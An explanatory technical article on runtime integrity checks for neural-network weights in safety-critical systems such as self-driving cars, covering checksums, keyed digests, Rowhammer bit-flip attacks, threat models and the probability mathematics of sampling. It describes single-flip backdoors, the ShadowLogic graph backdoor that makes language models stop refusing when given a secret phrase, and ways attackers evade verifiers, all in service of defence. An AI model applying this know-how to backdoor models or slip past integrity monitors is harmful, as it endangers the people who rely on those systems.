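# Sampling-based runtime integrity checks for neural networks in safety-critical systems

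## What it means to check a model's weights while it runs

A runtime integrity check compares a neural network's current weights with a trusted record of the correct ones while the system that depends on the network is operating. These checks matter most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in a car that steers by camera. Developers test such a network before release, but their results apply only to the weights they tested. A memory fault or an attacker can change the weights later, and the program will usually keep producing outputs from the altered weights without an error message.

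Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training. To find pedestrians in a camera image, a network multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats this over many layers. Two networks of the same design can run identical program code, yet one finds pedestrians and the other reads road signs because their weights differ. In most deployed systems the weights stay fixed between software updates, so during that time a check can compare them with a stored record and treat any difference as a fault or an attack.

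### How a computer stores and moves weights

Developers often train networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, which use one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. For use in a vehicle, they may convert the weights to 8-bit integers between −128 and 127 that share a scaling factor. A network of 25 million weights takes 100 MB at four bytes per weight and 25 MB at one byte per weight.

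Flipping some bits changes a weight far more than flipping others. Flipping the lowest bit of the 8-bit weight 12 gives 13, while flipping the top bit gives −116. The change can be much larger in floating-point numbers, where flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) examines an attack that searches for the most harmful bits in 8-bit networks. The attack chose the top bit in more than nine cases out of ten, mostly in weights with small values, and ten flips reduced an image classifier's accuracy from around 70% to 0.18%.

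The weights are stored in a file on flash memory or a disk. When the system starts, it copies them into main memory (DRAM) and, if the network runs on a separate graphics processor (GPU), from there into the GPU's own memory. Some loading methods skip main memory, and on many small computers the CPU and GPU share one memory. During each inference (one run of the network on one input), the chip fetches weights from this large memory into small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units. The copy in the large memory may stay there for hours, and every inference depends on it.

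### Why a signature at loading is not enough

Model files are usually protected by a digital signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes model signing as a way to create a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which computes a short value, the digest, from data of any length, and signs the digest with a private key. The recipient computes the digest again and uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to it. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format since March 2025. A simpler variant, without the signature, was used in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on widely scattered computers. Each inference machine computed a digest of the weights it had downloaded and discarded the weights if the digest differed from the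 training machines' value.

These procedures verify certain bytes at a certain moment. Suppose a car verifies its model's signature at 8:00 and a bit flips in DRAM at 8:40. The signature is still valid, and a second check of the file would pass, because the file on flash has not changed. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for language-model chips, starts from the limitation that authentication at load time does not guarantee integrity during inference. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models as they arrive on the GPU, which is about as late as a load-time check can run, but its threat model covers only tampering before the weights reach GPU memory. Current systems usually do little or no monitoring after the first verification, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025).

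Faults that arise at start-up can also last. In *FATCAT* (2026), one pulse during a robot's start-up could make it behave dangerously until someone shut it down. A load-time check of the file would not detect a fault that reached memory after the check.

Aviation engineers have dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software and data. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes the image in permanent storage, its transfer to working memory and the image held there. All three need protection, possibly against different kinds of fault, and the report suggests checking them all periodically so that errors do not accumulate.

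A runtime integrity check compares the weights in working memory with reference values from before deployment. The verifier, which may be a program or a piece of hardware, normally divides the weights into blocks, each with its own reference value. Each run of the check, called a round, may cover all the blocks or only some. If a block does not match, the verifier raises an alarm and the system switches to a fallback, which may be a trusted model, a clean copy of the weights or a safe manoeuvre such as pulling over.

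Software often rearranges or converts weights as it loads them, so a digest of the file may not match a digest of the same weights in memory. Engineers therefore have to compute the reference value from the layout the verifier will read, and recompute it after every legitimate update.

### What different digests can detect

The most direct reference value is a complete clean copy of the model. Comparing every byte with it detects any change, but the copy takes as much space as the model and the verifier has to read both. A digest is much smaller, but two different blocks can have the same digest, so the check can miss a change.

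The simplest digest is a checksum. Koopman (2023), in *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms*, describes the basic procedure, which is to add up the pieces of data, divide by a fixed number (the modulus), store the remainder, and later repeat the calculation and compare the results. For example, a block might contain four 8-bit weights, 5, −3, 12 and 7. A computer stores a negative weight as that number plus 256, so the bytes are 5, 253, 12 and 7. They add up to 277, and dividing by 256 leaves a remainder of 21, which is stored as the reference value. If the top bit of the third weight flips, the weight changes from 12 to −116 and its byte from 12 to 140. The sum is then 405 and the remainder 149, which doesn't match the reference value, so the verifier raises the alarm.

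The same block also shows how a checksum fails. The last column below uses a Fletcher checksum, which keeps two running totals modulo 255. The first total adds up the bytes, and the second adds up the successive values of the first, so a byte's position affects the result.

| Weights in memory | Change | Plain sum | Fletcher checksum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5, −3, 12, 7 | none | 21 | 22, 45 |
| 5, −3, −116, 7 | one top bit flipped | 149 | 150, 46 |
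| −123, −3, −116, 7 | two top bits flipped | 21 | 23, 48 |
| 65, −123, 72, 7 | three weights chosen to fit | 21 | 22, 45 |

Two flipped top bits add 128 twice, for a total of 256, which leaves the plain sum unchanged. The Fletcher checksum catches this case, and Koopman notes that this version detects every two-bit error in up to 254 bytes of data. It misses the change in the last row, where adding 60 to the first weight, subtracting 120 from the second and adding 60 to the third leaves both totals unchanged. Anyone who knows the method can work out such a change by hand. Koopman therefore calls checksums inherently insecure and recommends them only against unintentional corruption.

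For accidental errors, a cyclic redundancy code (CRC) is often much better than a sum. It treats the data as one long polynomial, divides it by another polynomial, and keeps the remainder. With a well-chosen divisor, a CRC is certain to detect every error of up to a given number of bits, as long as the data are not too long. In simulations by Koopman and colleagues, a plain 32-bit sum missed about 1.6% of two-bit errors in 1,024 bits of data. An ideal 32-bit hash function that mixes all bits at random would miss only about one error in 4.3 billion (2³²), but it would not be guaranteed to detect any particular error, even a single flipped bit. A CRC gives no guarantee against an attacker, who can calculate a second change that cancels the first.

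Fast non-cryptographic hashes mix bits more thoroughly than sums do. The project page for xxHash, a widely used example, lists 59.4 GB/s for its fastest version on one core of a desktop processor, with the data already in the processor's cache. The same machine copied data from main memory at 28.0 GB/s, about half that rate, so memory speed would probably limit how fast xxHash could check weights stored there. The developers warn against using xxHash where an attacker chooses the input and benefits from a collision, which is two inputs with the same digest.

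Cryptographic hash functions, such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, are designed for that situation. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find data that produces a given digest, or two different pieces of data that produce the same digest. They are slower, however. In xxHash's speed comparison, the cryptographic hash BLAKE2 reached 1.1 GB/s, about a fiftieth of xxHash's top speed.

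Even SHA-256 fails if the attacker can overwrite the reference value, because anyone can compute a new digest for the altered weights. A keyed digest, or message authentication code, prevents this by including a secret key in the computation. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists three approved general-purpose methods: HMAC, KMAC and CMAC. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid digest for new weights, but an old block with its old digest will still match unless the system also tracks versions. The verifier in the car needs the key too, so the protection depends on how securely the car stores it.

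Some designs add a secret to a checksum that takes little compute. Li and colleagues' method reverses the signs of some weights in each group, in a pattern set by a 16-bit key, then sums the group and keeps only two bits of the result. Two bit flips in opposite directions can cancel in an ordinary sum, but here an attacker would have to guess which signs the key reversed. This makes evasion harder, though a two-bit digest is much weaker than a cryptographic one. The digest suits this kind of attack because the attacker tends to flip the most significant bits.

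### What a match does not prove

A matching digest is evidence that the weights have not changed, but it does not show that they were good to begin with. A network that never learned to recognise cyclists will pass every round, and so will one that a malicious developer trained to ignore a certain road sign, provided the reference value comes from that same model. Qi and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious but authorised models from their threat model, and Google (2023) made the equivalent point that users cannot answer every question they have about a model from its signature. Detecting such flaws requires road tests, test datasets and searches for hidden behaviour.

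A digest changes whether a weight goes from 12 to 13 or from 12 to −116, although the first change will rarely affect what the car does. Someone still has to decide whether every change the check detects justifies stopping the vehicle.

### Before the output or alongside it

A synchronous check must finish before the system uses the model's output. An asynchronous check runs alongside inference, so the system may act on several outputs before the check finishes.

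Li and colleagues' check is synchronous. It computes the digest on weights the processor has just fetched from DRAM and compares it before the calculation continues. Qi and colleagues' hardware starts the arithmetic after a partial check but holds back the results until the full check succeeds. This is also synchronous in the sense that matters for safety, since no output leaves the chip early. Both teams evaluated their designs in simulation and checked all the weights that inference read, so their results do not cover sampling, asynchronous checking or vehicles. *FATCAT* proposes asynchronous checking as one of its defences, with the verifier running in idle periods or at set intervals, because hashing every weight at each inference would add noticeable delay.

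Whichever form engineers choose, they have to look for a gap between checking a weight and using it. Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". Spoczynski and Melara describe a common case in which the main processor verifies a model, the system copies it to the GPU, and an attacker with access to GPU memory or the connection changes it before inference begins. A synchronous check can leave a smaller gap of the same kind. If the verifier reads a block from DRAM and the network reads it again a few milliseconds later, they may get different bytes. The gap closes only if the network uses the same copy that the verifier checked and nobody can alter that copy in between.

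With an asynchronous check, an altered weight can influence outputs from the moment it changes until the alarm. The length of that period is the detection time. The designer accepts some exposure and tries to keep it short.

### Fifty milliseconds to answer

In a real-time system, a correct answer that arrives after its deadline counts as a failure. For example, a car's camera might deliver an image every 50 ms, and the network must process each image before the next one arrives. If inference takes 35 ms, 15 ms remain for everything else. A synchronous check that adds 9 ms fits, but one that adds 20 ms makes the system miss its deadline on every image, so the car plans its braking from an outdated image of the road.

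An asynchronous check may take 200 ms and spread its work over four images, but it still competes with inference for processor time and memory bandwidth (the amount of data the memory can deliver per second). If this occasionally slows inference from 35 ms to 52 ms, the system misses deadlines even though nothing waits for the check. The slowest cases therefore matter more than the average slowdown.

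Reading fewer weights per round eases both problems but lengthens the detection time. The table assumes a 100 MB model, one round per image, and hashing at the 1.1 GB/s listed for BLAKE2, a speed that a small vehicle computer may not reach. The verifier checks the blocks in order, which is called a sweep. The last column gives the approximate time before the verifier returns to a block that changed just after it was checked.

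| Sampling rate (share of blocks per round) | Data per round | Hashing time per round | Longest wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1 MB | 0.9 ms | 5 s |
| 10% | 10 MB | 9 ms | 0.5 s |
| 100% | 100 MB | 91 ms | over 50 ms |

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car covers 100 metres in the first row's five seconds and 10 metres in the second row's half second. That single core can't achieve the last row, because hashing the whole model takes longer than the interval between images. A faster hash could make it possible. For example, xxHash runs at memory-copying speed and would read 100 MB in under 4 ms, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker who knows the hash.

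For larger models, memory bandwidth becomes the limit. Reading 10 GB every 50 ms requires 200 GB/s, about twice the 100 GB/s that Spoczynski and Melara give as typical for a main processor and a fifth of the 1 TB/s they give for a GPU. Inference also needs that bandwidth. A verifier that picks its blocks at random uses the same resources per round as a sweep. Its probability of detection grows with each round, but there is no fixed limit on how long detection can take.

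## Who could change the weights, and what the check must trust

A verifier that reads part of the model in each round can easily miss a change confined to a few blocks, and it gives no protection against someone who can switch it off. Its designers therefore need to know how small a harmful change can be and what else an attacker could access. Possible causes range from a particle striking a memory chip to an attacker who controls the operating system. Most of the evidence comes from attack experiments on image classifiers and workstation GPUs. None of those experiments tested sampling, asynchronous checking or a vehicle, so they provide evidence about the threat but little about how well any check would work against it.

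### Random faults and error-correcting memory

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, which a stray particle or a failing cell can change. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2021) reports tests of GPU memory in a neutron beam. It lists autonomous vehicles among the high-reliability systems that use GPUs, and says that errors in several bits at once make up a growing share of the total.

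Most random bit flips do little harm to an 8-bit network. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated 100 random flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and accuracy fell by only 0.6%. Floating-point networks are more fragile. In the same paper, a floating-point ResNet-18 stopped working after the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was flipped. A random flip in a 32-bit weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit.

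The usual protection is error-correcting memory (ECC). When the processor writes data, the memory controller computes and stores a few extra bits, each recording whether a certain subset of the data contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the data back, the controller recomputes these bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the mismatches identify which one, and the controller flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the controller can detect the error but can't locate the flipped bits. Three flips can produce the same mismatches as a single flip somewhere else, in which case the controller flips a correct bit and passes on wrong data without a warning.

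ECC resembles a synchronous integrity check because it examines data as the processor reads it. However, the controller computes new ECC bits at every write, so if a program overwrites a weight, the memory will hold valid ECC bits for the wrong weight. A runtime integrity check uses a reference value from before deployment, so it can detect changes made by a write as well as those that happen without one.

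### From thirteen flips to one

In their main experiment, Rakin and colleagues chose which bits to flip instead of flipping them at random. They ranked the bits of the same 8-bit ResNet-18 by how much each would increase the network's error, flipped the worst one, and repeated the search. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 categories. The attacker needs to know the weights and have a small sample of input images, but not the correct labels. Smaller 8-bit networks needed 6 to 31 flips over repeated trials.

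Rakin and colleagues contributed the search for which bits to flip, and pointed to Rowhammer as a way to flip them. In Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this to the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. They obtained eight flips across four memory banks (separately operated sections of a chip) and tried four of the eight on image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights.

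Two of those four flips lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. The other two changed less significant bits and had almost no effect. One of the harmful flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The accuracies reported after a flip are the lowest from 50 attempts, each of which moved the model so that the flip hit a different weight. For one of the harmful flips, though, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the accuracy on average across five networks. Networks with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged, because none of the available flips lined up with their top exponent bit.

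The attacker in this experiment needs to run a program on the victim's GPU, with data in the same memory bank. ECC must also be off, because it would have corrected these single flips. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. At 10%, a 35 ms inference would take 38.5 ms, which still fits a 50 ms deadline but leaves less time for a synchronous check.

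A backdoor is harder to notice than a drop to 0.1% accuracy, because the network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) installed backdoors in full-precision networks with one bit flip each, a method they call OneFlip. Earlier backdoor attacks of this kind needed tens or hundreds of flips. On inputs with the trigger, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.06%. One of the four datasets consisted of photographs of traffic signs. Li and colleagues' conference slides illustrate a backdoor with speed-limit signs from 20 to 120 km/h that a network classifies as stop signs.

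Quantized networks, whose weights are low-precision integers, are also vulnerable. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports a similar single-flip method for them, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Test images without the trigger would be unlikely to reveal either backdoor, but comparing the weights would reveal both, provided the verifier reads the block containing the flipped bit.

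### One block among thousands

The important quantity for a sampling check is the number of tampered blocks, k. It can't exceed the number of altered weights and may be smaller if several share a block.

The 8-bit ResNet-18 takes up about 11.6 MB, which the verifier could divide into roughly 2,800 blocks of 4 KB. The 13 flips from 2019 touch at most 13 blocks, or less than 0.5% of the model. A single-flip backdoor touches one block, so a round that reads a random 1% of the blocks has a 1% chance of finding it. Smaller blocks do not change that chance at a fixed sampling rate, but they let the verifier locate the damage more precisely.

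Attackers who need several flips may not be able to put them all in one block. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* (2025) criticises earlier backdoor attacks on vision transformers for needing flips less than 4 KB apart, which it considers infeasible with Rowhammer in practice. If that limit holds, each flip falls in a different 4 KB block, and the verifier has more chances to find one. However, later experiments on GPUs found pairs of flips within the same 16 bytes, although an attacker has to search for such places and cannot choose them freely.

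Researchers have shown that a single flip can be enough to cause a dangerous change in both floating-point and integer networks, and in such cases the spacing of flips makes no difference. A designer should therefore not assume that a dangerous change will be large, and the cautious assumption for any sampling check is k = 1.

### From flipped bits to control of the computer

GPU memory also contains page tables, which map the addresses programs use to physical memory locations. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to alter a page table on an A6000 with ECC off. An ordinary user's program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' memory.

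The team used that access to extract secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptographic library while it was running on the GPU. They also changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell to about 0.1% although every weight was still correct. Finally, they gained root access, which is full administrative control, to the main computer by falsifying values that NVIDIA's driver accepted from the GPU without checking.

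They did this with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, but the falsified values were in buffers that the GPU was allowed to write. The attack became public in April 2026, along with two similar attacks from other teams, GDDRHammer and GeForge. According to The Hacker News, GeForge works only with the IOMMU off.

These results show that an attacker who starts with only bit flips may be able to gain root access by altering page tables and driver data, without needing to change any weights. A weight check would have nothing to detect until the attacker could already disable it. The attacker can also steal keys. If a verifier runs on the GPU and keeps the key for its digests in GPU memory, this attacker can read the key and compute valid digests for new weights.

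At that point the standard advice was to turn on ECC. Lin, Qu and colleagues showed in *GPUThor* (August 2026) that this was not enough. They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they obtained between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with the 16 reported in *GPUHammer*. If the A6000's rate held throughout its memory, a 100 MB model would occupy more than 11,000 cells that the attack could flip.

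ECC would still have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but the rest were enough for an attack. The team examined four memory banks on each card, and its per-bank averages imply almost 190,000 flips in total. ECC can correct a flip that is alone in the unit it protects, which is thought to be 16 bytes on these cards, and only 387 pairs and two triples shared a unit.

The team could test this directly only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the ECC setting. With ECC on, they caused an uncorrectable double-bit error about once an hour, and each forced a GPU reset. They also gained root access to the host. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the final stage of gaining access to memory took less than two minutes. The paper demonstrates root access with ECC on only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the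 error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported it for all four cards.

One route used a triple-bit error that ECC miscorrected to the wrong value, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The other required the IOMMU to be off and used double-bit errors, which ECC does detect. However, the GPU takes about 10 ms to stop after detecting one, and programs continue to use the corrupted data in the meantime. The attackers needed less than 1 ms to change their own privileges on the host. An asynchronous check can likewise detect an error too late to prevent the damage.

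The response to the alarm can also disable the fallback. On these cards, an uncorrectable error aborts every running program and leaves the GPU unusable until it is reset. If a vehicle's fallback is a clean copy of the model on the same GPU, the vehicle would lose both. The fallback therefore needs to run on other hardware, at least for this kind of failure.

A runtime integrity check would find a wrongly repaired weight when it reads the block, which is a good argument for using the check together with ECC. The Next Web described such a weight as one that "nobody will find", which is fair for a system that relies on ECC alone.

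NVIDIA now recommends using both ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors, and restricting untrusted programs. A sudden rise in corrected errors can be a sign of an attack in progress, but Lin and colleagues note that the error counter on the GPUs they tested becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Workstation cards and car computers

*GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* demonstrated memory flips on workstation cards, none of which is made for cars. *GPUThor* found no flips on several other GPUs, including the RTX 4090, the laptop RTX 3080 and the A30 server card. It could not determine whether these chips resist Rowhammer or would only need a more sophisticated attack.

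Car computers often use LPDDR, a low-power type of memory developed for phones, so results from graphics memory do not transfer directly. But LPDDR can also be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* cites earlier laboratory work in which about 4,800 activations of a row could flip a bit in LPDDR4, compared with about 12,300 on the A6000 tested in the paper. Other researchers have carried out Rowhammer attacks on phones. These results do not show how a particular car computer would behave, because its memory may contain defences that those devices lacked.

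In the GPU experiments, the attacker could already run a program on the card, which is easy for someone who rents part of a cloud server. In a car, the attacker would first have to install a malicious program or take over a legitimate one, perhaps an entertainment app or a navigation service. A computer that runs only the driving software gives the attacker fewer ways to do this than one that also runs downloaded apps on the same processor.

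### What must stay out of reach

The table lists four kinds of threat, from weakest to strongest, assuming that the reference value was made from good weights before deployment.

| What changes the weights | Does the check work? | What must stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | Yes, once the verifier reads the damaged block. A CRC is usually enough. | No one is trying to evade the check, but a single fault should not be able to damage both the weights and the reference value, or stop the verifier unnoticed. |
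| Attacker who can only flip bits | Yes, if the flips do not cancel out in the digest, though a single tampered block may take many rounds to find. | The verifier, reference values, alarm path and page tables must be in memory where the attacker cannot cause flips. The attacker must not be able to predict which blocks come next. |
| Attacker who can overwrite the model file or the process's memory | Only if the verifier runs outside that process. | The verifier, reference values, secret keys, random choices and alarm path must all be outside the attacker's control. |
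| Attacker who controls the operating system | No, if the verifier is an ordinary program. A verifier in isolated hardware can work if it reads the weights that the network actually uses. | Everything in the row above, and also the verifier's access to memory and its share of processor time. |

*GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* show that an attacker can move from the second row to the last row. Anyone relying on a design that is safe only against bit flips therefore needs a separate reason to believe the attacker cannot reach the page tables.

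The verifier is as obvious a target as the reference value, because an attacker who can write to the verifier's memory can make every comparison succeed. Replacing the model file doesn't affect the copy in memory until the next start, when a signature check should reject the new file. If the system instead computes its reference value from whatever file it loads, the altered weights will pass every round.

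Random choices need protection because an attacker who knows the schedule can work around it. With a sweep, the attacker can alter a block just after the verifier has read it. Unpredictable choices remove that advantage, and they matter even more against an attacker who can overwrite memory at will, who could otherwise put the correct weights back before each check. An attacker limited to Rowhammer probably can't restore the weights. In *GPUHammer*, each of the eight bits flipped in only one direction, so more hammering would not restore it.

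Even perfectly random sampling can miss brief changes. Suppose an attacker alters one block for three camera images, about 150 ms, while the car approaches a junction, and then restores it. A verifier that reads a random 1% of blocks per image has about a 3% chance of reading that block while it is altered, and later rounds will find nothing wrong. Against an attacker who can do this, a sampling check can't replace measures that stop other programs from writing to the weights.

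The alarm path is easier to overlook. If the verifier sends a message only when it finds a mismatch, an attacker can defeat the check by blocking that message. It is safer for the verifier to send a regular "all clear" to a separate controller, which starts the fallback if the message does not arrive. Each message needs a counter and a keyed digest, or the attacker could record one and resend it later. However, a crashed verifier or a loose cable will also stop the car.

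An attacker who controls the operating system can combine all of these methods and also deny the verifier processor time. This is the main reason for putting the verifier in a trusted execution environment or on a separate chip. Isolation protects the verifier's own code and keys, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier is reading the right memory.

### Correct weights in an altered system

*Deep TROJ* (2024) describes an attack that can leave the original weights intact while making the network use different ones. By flipping a bit in a page frame number, the part of a page-table entry that gives a physical location, an attacker can replace one block of weights with another. A verifier that reads the original physical location would miss the substitution, while one that follows the same page table as the network would detect it. However, an attacker who controls the operating system could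 give the verifier and the network different page tables, so an isolated verifier needs a trustworthy way to learn which physical memory the network is using.

The reference value may also cover too little of the model. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* describes an attack that flips bits in the scale factors shared by groups of integer weights. If engineers compute digests only for the integers, a changed scale factor can alter the effect of a whole group of weights without causing a mismatch. Scale factors are easy to include because they take up little space compared with the weights, but engineers have to remember to include them.

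A digest of the weights also doesn't cover the computation graph, which specifies the operations a network performs and their order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to the graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The added operations checked the user's request for a secret phrase and, if they found it, changed the model's internal calculations to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The modified models complied with 62% and 70% of the harmful test requests, up from 0% for both originals. Responses took only about 1.2% longer, so a user would be unlikely to notice the delay.

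This attack did not need to alter the existing weights, so Schulz and colleagues conclude that ordinary checksums of the weights are ineffective against it. They recommend hashing or signing the complete graph. They experimented on language models but cite related work in which a changed graph made a person-identification network fail to recognise a particular individual. That task is closer to what a car's camera system does, though the network was not tested on a vehicle.

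A digest of the graph file would protect the graph only until it is loaded. During operation, the graph is a sequence of instructions and settings in memory, which an attacker can change just as they can change weights. *GPUBreach* shows an attack at an even lower level, where a cuBLAS instruction was altered but the weights and graph were correct. A runtime check against this kind of attacker therefore has to cover both the graph in memory and the code that performs the calculations. These are usually much smaller than the weights, so a verifier may be able to read them in full every round and sample only the weights.

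Some harmful changes happen before the reference value exists. *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who takes part in training and prepares a model that later needs fewer bit flips to become malicious. A runtime check can detect the later flip, but not that the released model was unusually easy to subvert.

Altered inputs also leave the weights unchanged. If someone puts a carefully designed sticker on a road sign, or changes the image between the camera and the network, every weight will still match its reference value. A brief fault in the intermediate results of one inference does not change the weights either, so a check of the weights will not find it. The fault can produce a wrong output and disappear when the next image overwrites those results.

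## What random sampling guarantees: the probability theory

The chance that a verifier misses a change when it samples blocks at random depends on how many blocks hold altered weights, how much of the model the verifier reads and how long the change lasts. Random sampling finds widespread changes quickly but is slow to find a change in a single block. A verifier that reads the blocks in order finds a single-block change sooner, provided the change stays in place.

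The calculation is the same for any stored data, and most tests of it have not involved vehicles. Researchers have instead sampled files in cloud storage, records of how a model was trained, and the working memory of a language-model server. Only the server check ran alongside a working system.

Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, is a realistically sized example. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted 74,349,986 weights in the convolution layers of its 19 neural networks. These layers pass small filters over an image. At 32 bits each, the weights take up about 297 MB, or 72,608 blocks of 4 KiB. If a verifier starts a round every 50 ms and reads 1% of the blocks in each round, it reads 726 blocks, or 3 MB, per round and about 59 MB per second. All the Apollo figures below are calculated from these assumptions.

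### The chance of a miss in one round

A very small model shows where the formula comes from. Suppose it has ten blocks, two of them tampered, and the verifier reads three. There are 120 ways to choose three blocks out of ten, and 56 of them avoid both tampered blocks. If every choice is equally likely, the verifier misses the change with probability 56/120, or 47%. For a model of N blocks with k tampered ones, a verifier that reads s blocks misses them all with probability

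P(miss) = C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s blocks out of N.

A simpler formula is nearly as accurate. The sampling rate f is s/N, so each tampered block has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample. If the k blocks escaped independently of each other, they would all escape with probability

P(miss) ≈ (1 − f)ᵏ

The chances of missing each tampered block are not quite independent. If one tampered block is outside the sample, all s reads fall among the other N − 1 blocks, so each of those is slightly more likely to be read. The simple formula therefore slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so a designer who uses it won't overestimate detection. In the ten-block model, it gives 49% instead of 47%. For Apollo with 100 tampered blocks, it gives 36.60% instead of 36.58%. A single round that reads 1% of that model has a 63% chance of detecting the change.

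Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, prove limits on both sides of the exact value. They studied people who download a compressed language model and want to check that it really comes from the published weights. In the notation used here, their result is

1 − e^(−fk) ≤ P(detection) ≤ fk

The product fk is the average number of tampered blocks in a sample. If it is far below one, that round is unlikely to detect tampering, however cleverly the verifier chooses its random numbers. Liu and Tsai apply this to a language model with seven billion weights divided into about 27 million units. For a 95% chance of detecting the tampering, the verifier has to check about 3% of the model if 100 units are altered, but 95% if only one is. They conclude that spot checks are weakest where detection matters most and recommend checking the whole model where feasible.

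### Repeating the round

A verifier in a vehicle does not stop after one round. If it makes a new, independent choice each time, it has to miss the change in every round for the change to stay hidden, so after t rounds

P(miss) ≈ (1 − f)ᵏᵗ

To bring the chance of a miss down to δ, the verifier needs

t ≥ ln δ / (k ln(1 − f)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (fk)

rounds, rounded up. For 99% detection, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so a quick estimate is 4.6 divided by fk. The table gives the results for Apollo.

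| Tampered blocks (k) | Detection in one round | Rounds for 99% detection | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 459 | 23 s |
| 2 | 2.0% | 230 | 11.5 s |
| 10 | 9.6% | 46 | 2.3 s |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5 | 0.25 s |
| 726 (1% of the model) | 99.9% | 1 | 0.05 s |

The detection time is inversely proportional to the number of tampered blocks. An attack that must alter ten blocks gives the verifier ten times as many to find as an attack that must alter one. Any defence that forces an attacker to alter more blocks therefore shortens the detection time, even if it stops no attacks by itself.

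With one tampered block, the verifier has an even chance of finding it within 3.5 s and takes 5 s on average. The 23 s in the first row is the 99th percentile, so one change in a hundred goes undetected for longer than that, and the formula gives no upper limit on detection time.

Detection time depends almost entirely on what fraction of the model the verifier reads per second. Reading 2% every 100 ms detects tampering about as fast as reading 1% every 50 ms, so engineers can choose whichever interval disturbs inference less. Using a smaller model shortens detection time much more. Schmedding and colleagues counted 5,811,616 convolution weights in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Those weights would fill 5,676 blocks. Still reading 726 blocks per round, the verifier would find a single tampered block with 99% probability in 1.7 s.

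Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of formula in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* for a check that runs while a language model serves users. The check samples the model's attention memory, which holds intermediate results from the text so far, rather than its weights. Each round, their program made 128 draws from 1,024 memory slots but could draw the same slot twice, which their first analysis overlooked. If one slot is corrupted, repeated draws raise the number of rounds needed for a 99% chance of detection from 35 to 37. At Apollo's lower sampling rate, they would raise it only from 459 to 461.

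Wei and colleagues then corrupted four slots, and after about 17 rounds the program had located two. Each slot had an 88% chance of discovery by then, so the probability of finding two or fewer was 7%. The chance of finding at least one, which is enough to trigger an alarm, was over 99.9%. However, a verifier that has found one altered block may well have missed others, so a system that repairs its weights after an alarm should check or reload the whole model.

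### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The formula holds only if the random choices are fresh in every round and secret from the attacker. If the verifier's random number generator starts from the same seed whenever the car starts, every drive repeats the same sequence of samples. An attacker who has worked out the sequence can then pick a block that the verifier will not read for minutes. A secret key combined with a counter that never repeats prevents this, as does a hardware source of randomness.

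The probability of detection also depends on how long the change lasts, because the exponent t counts only the rounds run while the altered weights are in memory. If an attacker restores the correct weights after 20 rounds, later rounds cannot detect the change.

Finally, reading a tampered block has to reveal the change. If the digest has b bits and behaves like a random number, an altered block matches its reference value by accident with probability 2⁻ᵇ. Reading the block again gives the same digest and the same false match, so more rounds don't help. For one tampered block, the chance of a miss after t rounds is

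P(miss) = 2⁻ᵇ + (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)(1 − f)ᵗ

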